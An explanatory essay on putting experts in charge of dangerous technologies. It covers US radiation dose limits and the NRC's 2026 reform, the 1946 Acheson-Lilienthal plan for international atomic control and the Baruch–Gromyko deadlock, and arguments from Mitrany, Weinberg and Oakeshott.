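# Expert control of dangerous technologies and the objection that it treats politics as a technique

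## What does it mean to put experts in charge of a dangerous technology?

Technocracy is rule, or a share in rule, by people who hold power because of their knowledge rather than through election or inheritance. Since 1945 scientists, administrators and some statesmen have proposed a limited form of it for technologies that can cause catastrophe. Expert bodies would decide what anyone may build and under what inspection, instead of leaving this to the ordinary bargaining of parties and governments. The best-known proposal is the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. People now make similar proposals for advanced artificial intelligence.

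In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a reply to the economist Glen Weyl on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that only critics use the word "technocracy", and that they combine several disputes under it: whether anyone should plan from above at all, whether a formula or a person's judgement should settle cases, how democratic the government is, whether expert or popular opinion should weigh more, and whether planners consult the people they affect. The complaint is fair, since a ministry can consult farmers carefully and then let agronomists decide. The word is most useful when it describes only the basis on which someone holds power, without implying approval or disapproval.

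### The permitted dose near a reactor

In the United States, a nuclear plant may expose a member of the public to no more than 100 millirem of radiation a year, and a worker to no more than 5,000. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body.) *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), an article in Reason, a magazine that favours looser limits, puts the average American's yearly dose from nature and medical imaging combined at about 620 millirem, the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis at 770, and the dose from living within a few miles of a plant for a year at 0.1. Setting the two limits meant deciding what harm each dose causes, how much harm is acceptable, who should bear it, and who may overrule the people who decide.

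How much harm a given dose of radiation causes is a factual question, and a hard one. At high doses the evidence is good, and much of it comes from survivors of the atomic bombings. At low doses researchers are looking for "a very small increase in cancer risk over a very large background", as David Brenner, who directs a radiation research centre at Columbia University, put it in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). American regulators estimate the risk at low doses with the linear no-threshold model, which extends a straight line from the high-dose evidence down to zero. The model assumes that half the dose carries half the risk and that no dose is entirely safe.

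The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses American reactors, calculates the cancer risk from a lifetime at the limit of 100 millirem a year in its 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. Seventy years at that dose makes 7 rem. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, the added chance of dying of cancer is 7 × 0.0005 = 0.0035, or 0.35 of a percentage point. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a lifetime at the limit would raise that figure to 20.35 percent.

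Experts disagree about whether the linear model holds at low doses. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025), a review by researchers at a government laboratory for nuclear energy, found no statistically significant harm in studies of doses below 10,000 millirem received slowly, and concluded that present protection may be "overly conservative". The finding is weaker than it sounds, because a study too small to detect an increase of a third of a percentage point over a background rate of 20 percent would report no significant effect even if there was one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the linear model because it found no alternative with scientific consensus. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded that a safe dose, if there is one, is no higher than 1,000 millirem.

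Better evidence could in principle end that dispute, but it could not show whether 0.35 of a percentage point is acceptable in exchange for electricity. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that attempts to run societies by optimisation have no established science of which goal to optimise. In 1991 the commission set the worker limit so that a worker's risk of fatal cancer from radiation roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. That benchmark is sensible only to someone who already accepts the deaths in other industries.

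The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance also values avoiding one person-rem (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten) at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. Under its 2026 proposal, an operator whose doses are within the limits could decline to add a shield that costs more than this for each person-rem it saves. At the risk given above, this is a little over $10 million per death averted. The commission derives the value from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Economists can measure that willingness to pay, but the measurement does not settle whether it should determine how much shielding an operator installs.

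The limits also depend on who bears the harm. A worker may receive fifty times the dose allowed for a neighbour. For a worker who took the full 5,000 millirem in each of 40 years, the same multiplication gives an added risk of about 10 percentage points, though in practice few workers come near the limit. The proposal would let people who care for hospital patients under radiation treatment receive 2,000 millirem, because they consent and the patient benefits. It would also let some workers exceed the annual limit if their earlier doses had been low, but not minors or women who have declared a pregnancy. Each of these distinctions rests on a view about consent, benefit and vulnerability that cannot be derived from measuring radiation.

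Factual and political questions cannot always be cleanly separated. Where the evidence runs out, someone has to pick an assumption, as the commission did in 1991 when it adopted the linear model "as a policy matter". A scientist can say how uncertain the model is, but whether to err towards too much protection or too little, and who should bear the consequences, are political choices even when a physicist makes them.

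### Advice, delegation and guardianship

The remaining question, who may overrule the experts, separates three degrees of expert power.

The weakest form of expert control is advice, where experts recommend and someone else decides. Around 1990, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists, recommended that countries cut the radiation limit for workers from 5,000 millirem a year to an average of 2,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined in 1991, citing its own experience, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare a lower limit. Those who receive advice can also restrict their advisers' role. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that Congress wrote into law in 1957. Following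 a presidential order, the NRC is confining the panel mainly to the reviews required by statute and removing its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Barring significant objections, the change takes effect in February 2027.

Delegation goes further, because a legislature or government gives a body power to decide within limits, while keeping the power to change or withdraw the mandate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which calls itself "an expert, technical agency" in the press release *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), is one such delegate. The limits it sets bind every operator, but Congress wrote the law it acts under, and the president nominates its members.

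A dispute that began in 2025 shows how much that retained power can matter. For some fifty years, American operators have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the dose limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both this rule and the linear model, claiming in the order that the two "lack sound scientific basis" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). On 15 July 2026 the commission proposed keeping the linear model and the general dose limits but replacing the "reasonably achievable" rule with fixed trigger points and cost tests. Comments closed at the end of August, and the change could take effect early in 2027.

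The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the old rule to a 55-mile-an-hour road on which drivers must also go as slowly as they reasonably can. According to Texas Public Radio, he also cited a motive outside radiation science, the urgent demand for electricity from data centres and industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), a statement from an advocacy group, accuses the commission of bending to political pressure while confirming the science. The accusation has some merit. The commission rejected petitions to abolish the rule in 2021, and since then it has, by its own account, found no better model, while its mandate is mainly what has changed.

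This does not mean that the president overrode a scientific finding. How far to reduce doses that are already low is largely a value judgment about caution, and an elected president has some claim to make it. The commission did not give way on the model itself, where the order made a scientific claim. People near nuclear facilities still have an interest in the outcome because, as Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, they could receive higher doses than they do now. The proposal would raise the level that plants must normally observe for airborne releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. For someone who received the full amount for 70 years, the added risk of fatal cancer would rise from about 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points.

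Replacing the word "reasonable" with a dollar figure also removes less judgement than it may seem to. Whoever sets the figure makes a single choice for every plant, which plant managers and inspectors used to make separately. Formulas still have two real advantages, which Alexander cites in their defence in Astral Codex Ten. Outsiders can inspect them, and officials find them harder to bend case by case.

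The third degree is guardianship, the political scientist Robert Dahl's name for rule by a qualified minority whom the ruled cannot remove. For the reactor, it would mean a permanent body of radiation scientists who chose their own successors and set a figure that no parliament, president or court could alter. The United States has no such arrangement, but delegation can move towards guardianship without a formal decision. A legislature may never be able to use its power to take back the mandate if it cannot follow its agency's reasoning or would have to leave a treaty to do so.

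### Where the idea came from

In 1819 the French writer Henri de Saint-Simon made an early argument that the people who produced and the people who had knowledge should direct common affairs. If France lost its three thousand leading scientists, artists and craftsmen, he wrote, the nation would become a body without life. If it instead lost thirty thousand princes, ministers, bishops and rich landowners, the French would grieve out of kindness, but in his view the state would not be harmed. The authorities put him on trial for the comparison.

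A century later the American economist Thorstein Veblen applied the argument to factories. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) he claimed that business owners profit by holding production down to keep prices up, while the engineers who understand the machinery could run it at full capacity. He imagined a "soviet of technicians" in charge of industry, but thought it a remote prospect.

The engineer Howard Scott tried to build a movement around the claim that engineers should replace politicians and units of energy should replace money. The idea was briefly very popular in the winter of 1932–33, when American banks were failing. Scott and the geophysicist M. King Hubbert founded Technocracy Incorporated in 1933. Roosevelt's New Deal soon offered relief without abolishing prices or elections, and the movement dwindled.

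In 1933, as part of the New Deal, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams for flood control, navigation and cheap electricity across a poor river basin. Its engineers and agronomists worked largely free of day-to-day party politics, but the president appointed its three directors with the Senate's consent, and Congress could rewrite its charter. This was delegation to experts, far from Scott's programme. One of the directors, David Lilienthal, became the TVA's best-known advocate, and in 1946 he led the panel that drafted the basis of the atomic plan.

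The wartime atomic project gave scientists more prestige than any of these schemes, but little authority. An army general ran it. When the government asked four leading physicists in June 1945 about using the bomb against Japan, they replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use, but that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political problems that atomic power raised. Other scientists on the project had urged a demonstration before witnesses. Both groups gave advice, and the president made the decision. But because of secrecy, almost nobody outside the project could judge what the weapon meant for the future, and after the war many of the project's scientists concluded that they could not leave the subject to politicians.

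### What makes a technology a candidate

Most dangerous things never prompt proposals to put experts in charge. Cars kill many people every year, and governments regulate them through ordinary politics and trial and error. Engineers study crashes, and legislators change the rules. Trial and error fails when a single error could kill millions. The rules then have to come before the accident, which gives people who can foresee it a standing they would not otherwise have.

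A second reason is that civilian and military uses can be hard to separate. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. Banning them would mean giving up the fuel, but a government that has them is closer to a weapon, so other governments want someone competent to inspect the plant. When few people understand a technology, experts are necessary but also hard to supervise, because legislators cannot easily check what they say. Setting a limit on the radiation dose near a working reactor is an easy case by comparison. It also takes specialised knowledge, but a routine release does not threaten a city, and a government that regrets the limit can change it.

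In international proposals, a control regime is the set of rules, agencies and procedures that states use to jointly restrict a technology. Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. For nuclear material, inspectors do this mainly through safeguards, which are accounting, inspection and monitoring meant to detect whether a state has diverted material to weapons.

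A threshold is a stated quantity or capability at which a rule begins to apply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules set several. An employer must train a worker whose expected dose exceeds 100 millirem a year and must also monitor that worker individually if the expected dose exceeds 500. In "linear no-threshold", the word means a dose below which the body would suffer no harm. Regulators can require monitoring above 500 millirem whether or not such a harmless dose exists.

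Critics of expert control object that it treats politics as a technique, a set of written rules that anyone trained in them can apply. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott made the classic version of this objection in the 1940s. On this view, rivalry between states and disagreement among citizens about which risks are worth running have no solution that a competent staff could find. People settle them for a time through bargaining, persuasion and judgement, and must settle them again when circumstances change. Giving such a conflict to an expert body therefore does not end it. Either the conflict continues inside the body in technical terms, or a government that expects to lose refuses to take part.

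## What did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy propose?

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy, and the American government needed a position to present to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to develop one. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science. The committee appointed five consultants, including Barnard and Oppenheimer, and they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

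David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the five. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the only physicist, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. Charles Thomas was a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto, Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric, and Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. None was a diplomat or elected official. They worked almost full time for seven weeks, visited Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and questioned scientists, industrial experts and geologists.

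The five consultants said they began far apart and expected only to list some alternatives and the merits of each. A month later they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They credited this to their study of the facts, and predicted that other people who studied the facts as closely would have a similar experience. That prediction implies that study can resolve political disagreement, but their own agreement was weak evidence for it, because all five were Americans working on the same assignment. A Soviet official could have accepted every fact about uranium and still not wanted an American-designed agency to run the mines.

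The consultants took their goal as given and had to find the means of achieving it. The governments of the United States, Britain and Canada had committed themselves to seeking international control in November 1945, on the grounds that the bomb was uniquely destructive, that no defence against it existed and that no country could keep a monopoly of it. The consultants summarised these reasons but said that analysing them in detail was not part of their assignment.

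### Why inspection alone would not do

In 1946 the consultants unanimously rejected international inspection as the sole safeguard against countries making atomic bombs, though they kept it as one part of the system. They had started from the obvious scheme, in which every country would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Because civilian and military production share most of their steps, an inspector at a lawful plant would have to find out whether the operators were diverting material, or planned to.

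Inspection would take a great many very capable people. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and know the processes as well as the operators did, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium as a gas, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would be foreigners who could question staff of any rank, keep track of where scientists worked, and see industrial secrets. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good engineers would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

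They gave still more weight to politics. Inspection would openly question a government's good faith every day, among its own citizens. Some governments would obstruct or bribe inspectors, or face accusations of doing so, and a government that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start a secret programme of its own. The consultants called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty and wrote that no degree of technical competence could make police methods work against it. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, mainly inspects plants that nations own, so governments eventually adopted something close to what the consultants had rejected.)

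### Ownership by an international authority

The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous part of the industry. It would mine the uranium and run the plants that turned it into bomb material, and no country or company could lawfully do either. They reasoned that countries would then have nothing to compete for in these activities, and that without the rivalry the problem became "both hopeful and manageable".

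This central step in the plan turns a question about relations between states into one about how to design an organisation. It could remove rivalry only over what states handed over to the Authority. The United States and the Soviet Union would still have had opposed interests in Europe and Asia, and the Authority's conduct would have given them something new to dispute.

Ownership had a more solid advantage in that it left inspectors less to prove. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to establish what the ore is for. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owners say they intend. The same would hold for a reactor that made plutonium, the other bomb material. Here the consultants did replace a question about a government's motives, which inspectors are badly placed to answer, with one about physical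 facts, which they can often settle.

The rule was workable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can serve as a raw material for bombs only if uranium is used to start the process. Rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions, so the Authority would have a limited number of places to watch. The consultants claimed only that this would hold for the next decade or two. They thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a bomb in 1952. That bomb needed a fission explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would still have covered it.

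The consultants could not print all the facts they had used, because some were secret. They urged politicians to test their technical conclusions with the help of other experts, and were confident that laymen could do this.

### The line between dangerous and safe work

The consultants did not want the Authority to own everything. A complete monopoly "would be hard to live under", according to the chapter on safe and dangerous activities in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, and the scheme might in time lose support because of the irritation. They therefore defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the form of uranium that bombs use), or turning these into a weapon. A plant also counted as dangerous if its operators could use it for one of these purposes after a minor alteration.

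Under this definition, the Authority alone would mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that made plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives. Nations, universities and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also run power stations of 100 to 1,000 megawatts on specially treated fuel, which the consultants called a more marginal case. A government that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

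The safe part of the industry could not exist without fuel from the dangerous part. The Authority's own plants would generate, as a by-product, about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe power station, so an international monopoly would own about half of all atomic power.

In March 1946, engineers could largely determine where to draw the line between safe and dangerous activities. But the consultants warned that the line "will not stay fixed". New discoveries might make a safe activity dangerous, and someone would then have to take it away from countries that had invested in it. The consultants listed three candidates for making such decisions (the member governments, a United Nations body such as the Security Council, or the Authority's own administrators) but did not choose among them. A charter would have to state whose consent was needed to close a type of reactor that engineers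 reported had become dangerous.

### Running the Authority

The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them through ownership or leases. It would run the refineries and hold the stockpiles. Its scientists would also study atomic explosives, because the consultants thought only the best-informed body in the field could recognise new dangers.

The Authority would license work considered safe. A government that wanted a university research reactor, for example, would send the design to the Authority, which would approve it or suggest improvements, issue a licence and lease the fuel. Because the Authority still owned the fuel, the lease would give its staff a right of entry. Its researchers would visit occasionally, both to do research and to inspect. At power stations, visiting engineers would mainly offer technical advice. The consultants expected the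 engineers to learn more this way than by only inspecting, and were trying to make inspection less hostile by giving inspectors a job that operators would welcome. This could work at licensed plants whose operators wanted help, but it would do little about hidden plants.

The consultants tentatively suggested using a court when the Authority wanted to inspect places it had no right to enter. The Authority would present its grounds for suspicion to a body such as the International Court, and if the judges were satisfied, they would ask the government to admit inspectors. The consultants conceded that this raised "a host of questions", and they did not discuss what would happen if the government refused.

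The Authority would also face many other policy questions, such as what to pay a country for its uranium, which mines to work when it did not need them all, and how to dispose of large amounts of electricity inside another country's economy. The consultants called these questions extremely difficult, with serious social, economic and political implications, but repeatedly said they were confident that practical answers could be found. They left most of the questions unanswered, writing that a detailed American text would be premature because an answer would carry weight only if it came out of international discussion.

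### Denaturing

The plan for privately run power stations depended on denaturing, or mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element to make it unfit for weapons but still usable as fuel. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight but behave alike chemically. Diluting uranium-235 with enough of the heavier uranium-238, for example, makes it useless for a practical bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two again, so a government that wanted the bomb material back would need a smaller version of the huge separation plants at Oak Ridge.

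Much of the plan's appeal rested on denaturing, which allowed the consultants to offer governments and companies a large share of a new industry without having to trust them. Without it, the Authority could hardly have given up control of fuel for large reactors, and outsiders would have had little beyond tracers and small experiments. Time magazine called the statement that bomb materials could be denatured the "heart & soul" of the report.

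On 9 April, within two weeks of the publication of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release carried a statement on the limits of denaturing by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. For some materials, they wrote, denaturing would not completely prevent a bomb, though it would make the bomb much less effective. A country starting from nothing would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had a plant ready.

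The twelve scientists therefore advised against counting on a delay of even a year without reasonable assurance that no country had a hidden separation plant. Denaturing was unsound as a safeguard on its own because it required a search for such plants, the kind of inspection the consultants had hoped to keep small. The scientists still expected denaturing to be useful within the larger scheme, and pointed out that the consultants had never proposed to rely on it alone. But it could not replace trust between governments, as many readers had hoped it would.

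### Plants in many countries

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that a government might one day seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and that a United Nations guard could offer little more than token protection. It therefore proposed spreading the mines' output, the stockpiles and the large plants among countries, so that if one government seized its share, others could do the same. Its chapter on organisation estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war. The seizure would warn the other countries, which would have that time to respond.

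This part of the plan would use the location of plants to create a balance of power, so that security would depend on where they were built rather than on trusting states to behave well. But engineers cannot calculate such a balance without knowing which states are allied. Equal plants in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would balance if the three were independent powers, but would favour the West by two to one if Britain sided with the United States.

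The arrangement also had an economic drawback. The Authority would have to choose countries for its large plants on strategic grounds, although these plants would produce about half of all atomic electricity and some countries needed it far more than others. Each host government could decide where in the country to put the plant and how to distribute the power. The consultants left it to the charter's negotiators to plan how plants would be allocated among countries.

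### Staff and supervision

The consultants had argued that policing would attract poor recruits, so they relied on interesting work to attract good ones. They compared a purely policing body to the squads that had enforced Prohibition in the United States, and the Authority to the young airline industry, which drew able people because it was growing. They wanted staff from many countries, with attention to fair distribution among them.

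A good physicist might join the Authority because the work was attractive and still overlook a missing shipment if his own government asked him to. The consultants worried about the loyalty of inspectors in the system they rejected, but they proposed no safeguard against divided loyalty in their own Authority beyond the appeal of the work. They even hoped that having its own nationals on the staff would help each government feel close to the organisation, though a government might also turn to those nationals for favours.

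The consultants proposed that some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority much as congressional committees and the federal budget office oversee American agencies. The comparison makes control of such a dangerous industry sound like a familiar administrative task, but Congress can overrule an agency by majority vote, while any one of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto a decision. If correcting the Authority required the Council's agreement, any one of these governments could block it. The consultants wrote that the details would need working out and that none of these matters seemed to present "insuperable difficulties".

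### Who would give up what, and when

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The consultants expected this to change profoundly within five to twenty years, whatever the United States did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, little more than three years later. The consultants wanted the United States to give up its temporary advantage in stages, in exchange for a lasting system of international control.

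The United States would first disclose enough theory for the other delegations to understand the proposals. Acheson's committee estimated that this might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. Once governments had ratified a charter, the Authority would survey and take control of raw materials everywhere. It would take over production plants later, and weapons research could come last. If the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have its plants and would be better placed than anyone else to make bombs.

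The consultants did not say when the United States should stop making bombs or give up the ones it had. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop production at the start, and left the date to the American government. A Soviet reader could see that foreign geologists might be surveying Soviet territory while American factories were still producing bombs.

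Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not settle the timing of the steps, which depended on the motives and separate interests of the participating nations. They assigned it to "the domain of highest national policy", but claimed that they could separate it from the rest of the plan. The order of the steps, they wrote, might decide whether other countries accepted the scheme but would not affect whether it could operate. Once countries had joined, the mines and reactors would indeed run the same way whoever had made the first concession. But the Authority needed uranium from countries that had to agree first, so no one could show that the plan would work without knowing the terms on which those countries would consent.

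### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch was a financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted not to give away atomic secrets. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, he resented the publication of the consultants' report because he feared becoming a messenger for a policy that others had written. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to continue under him, partly to remain free to object. John Hancock, a banker and one of Baruch's associates, complained that atomic problems quickly became political ones and that scientists approached them with the inflexibility of their own field.

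On 14 June 1946 Baruch presented a plan that kept the Authority and its control of dangerous work. It added a list of offences, such as possessing an atomic bomb, for which a country would be punished, and it barred the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and destroy its stock after the Authority was established.

Baruch had found a real gap in the consultants' plan. It would warn other nations of a violation but left the response to them, "alone or in concert", without saying what they should do or who would decide. Engineering could not settle those questions. But Baruch's solution was to ask the Soviet Union to accept punishment by a body in which it could expect to be outvoted.

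Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing bombs within three months of concluding it. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to check compliance, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have given up its advantage before anyone knew what inspection the Soviet Union would allow. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and submitted its atomic industry to the Authority while the American bombs still existed.

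In July Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in their separate parts. The commission then waited for a scientific and technical committee, which considered only the physics and engineering requirements and disclaimed responsibility for judging political feasibility. In October the committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control technologically impossible, but that was not the question dividing the two governments. The Soviet member called the committee's conclusions hypothetical because the information, most of it American, was limited and incomplete.

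At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, with ten of its twelve members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not binding, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council could not agree and sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The talks continued until November 1949 with little movement on either side. Zaidi and Dafoe judge in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the talks had more than enough causes to fail.

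## What is the best case for control by scientists and administrators?

The collapse of the talks in 1949 shows that one plan could not win consent, but not whether experts should have such powers where governments are willing to grant them. Defenders of expert control have given several reasons for it, which justify very different amounts of power.

### Physical facts limit which controls can work

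An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had instead allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have guarded the ingredients in that world, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere, and even a skilled diplomat could not have made the 1946 scheme work.

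Negotiators who misunderstand the physics can agree on useless controls. Many readers of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report thought denaturing was a reliable safeguard until twelve scientists corrected them. This is a good reason to involve experts while governments are designing the controls, not only afterwards.

But the facts can rule out some options and still leave a choice among the rest. In 1946, international ownership of the mines, national ownership with inspectors, and a ban on all large reactors were all physically possible. The ban would have been the easiest to police, since any large reactor would have been a violation, but the world would have had to give up atomic electricity. Whether to accept that loss was a political choice, as is setting the dose limits near a reactor. *Nuclear Power as a Public Issue*, an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recommends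 that political institutions make such choices before risk analysts apply their science.

Experts also get facts wrong. Bostrom recounts that before Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons and were confident that it would be between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Laymen could not have corrected the calculation, so the case supports independent checking by other experts and wide safety margins.

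People can also too easily mistake authority in physics for authority in strategy. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) responded to a claim that only specialists in nuclear deterrence can hold an informed opinion on it. They described most of deterrence theory as a collection of suspect assumptions about how states would react, and warned that belief in special knowledge can lead those who control the weapons to make grave errors.

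The argument from physical facts therefore supports having experts advise. It also supports delegating decisions to them where the facts change faster than a legislature or a treaty conference can act, for example when a new process makes a safe type of reactor dangerous. In both cases the argument depends on the parties wanting the technology controlled, because a government that wants a bomb can use the same physics to hide one.

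### Shared work before shared government

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in Britain, thought that most plans for peace began with a step governments would refuse to take. Rosenboim (2013) describes how many internationalists of his time wanted to transfer some of nation-states' powers to a world organisation. In his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*, Mitrany instead proposed international agencies for single tasks such as shipping, aviation or disease control. His theory is known as functionalism because each agency's function would determine which countries joined it and what powers it had.

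Suppose the countries along a river set up an authority for navigation. It needs powers over dredging and tolls but none over schools or armies, so each government gives up little by joining. Shippers in every country come to depend on it. If a government later quarrels with its neighbour and wrecks the authority, its own shippers will object. If the arrangement works, the same governments may try another for electricity. Mitrany hoped that enough such ties would make war impractical without a world state. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, which operated across seven American states without a constitutional amendment.

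Mitrany also drew on experience. Arthur Salter, a British official who helped run Allied shipping in the First World War, wanted experts from national ministries to work together directly in international advisory bodies. *Experiments in international administration* (2015), a study of Salter, calls this a "depoliticised transnational expertocracy" and names Mitrany among the thinkers it inspired. Mitrany did not claim to offer a grand theory. "I represent an anxiety", Mitrany (1948) wrote in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, where he complained that reformers would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

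The record supports a modest version of his view, that rivals can share a task even if they remain just as dangerous to each other. The Universal Postal Union has carried mail between countries since 1874, though its members fought each other in two world wars. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1980. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Soviet scientists were also developing the smallpox virus as a weapon.

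The best reply to Mitrany is that a technology with military uses is the worst place to start applying his approach. A country benefits from a working postal service however much its neighbour benefits, but it loses when its neighbour gets a bomb. *World development and world government* (2015) notes that in the mid-twentieth century people commonly believed that solving economic problems would solve political ones. Hans Morgenthau, a leading political realist, doubted that technical methods could resolve conflicts of power, yet he later praised Mitrany's approach, which at least did not require states to surrender everything at once.

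Functionalism supports delegating narrow tasks whose results the participants already want, even if they agree about nothing else. Protecting the ozone layer, which every country needs, suits the theory better than sharing out uranium.

### Dangers that outlast governments

The physicist Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American reactor research. In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", a 1971 lecture printed in Science the next year, he wrote that "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society". Nuclear engineers offered almost unlimited energy from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume. In exchange, they asked society for constant vigilance and for longer-lasting institutions than it was used to. *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996), the Japanese translation of a sequel, repeated these terms more than twenty years later.

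The demand arises because plutonium stays dangerous for far longer than governments last. Plutonium-239 loses half its radioactivity in about 24,000 years, so a store of it takes about 240,000 years to fall to a thousandth of its original strength. Throughout that time, someone has to keep it away from people and from bomb makers, and know what to do if a container leaks. Weinberg compared the body of experts he had in mind to the "military priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons against accidental use, with each generation training the next.

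He hoped that burying waste in deep salt would make the longest task, guarding the waste, unnecessary. In 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission chose an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, for this purpose. The state's geologists objected, and investigators found old boreholes through which water could reach the salt. The commission gave up the site within about two years. A permanent body that nobody outside could overrule would have had less reason to listen to the geologists.

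The proposal is somewhat ironic, because Weinberg had coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) explains the term as engineering that gets round problems people usually regard as social or political. Weinberg's bargain would instead make the reactors depend on a social institution that nobody had yet built. Better engineering might still reduce the work of guarding the waste. Advocates of molten-salt reactors, which Weinberg's own laboratory developed, argue that these could consume most of the longest-lived elements in the waste, so that it would need guarding only for centuries.

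The economist Allen Kneese spent his career practising benefit-cost analysis, which adds up the gains and losses of a policy in money. In *The Faustian Bargain*, he replied that the method could not determine whether society should accept Weinberg's terms, because the questions were ethical. The choice of discount rate illustrates the difficulty. If an analyst discounts future losses at 5 percent a year, a billion dollars of damage in 500 years counts as about 2.5 cents today. At a rate of zero, it counts as a billion dollars. The analyst cannot determine by measurement which rate is fair to people who are not yet born.

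Weinberg wrote that nuclear specialists could only take part in the choice to accept the bargain, not make it on society's behalf. He went further in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*. American voters had just defeated proposals for a nuclear moratorium by two to one, but he argued that a main energy source would not survive if a third of the public feared or rejected it. His prediction was too gloomy, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. His point about consent has held up better, and Slovic (1994), in *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power*, judged that scientists and policy makers had been slow to recognise it.

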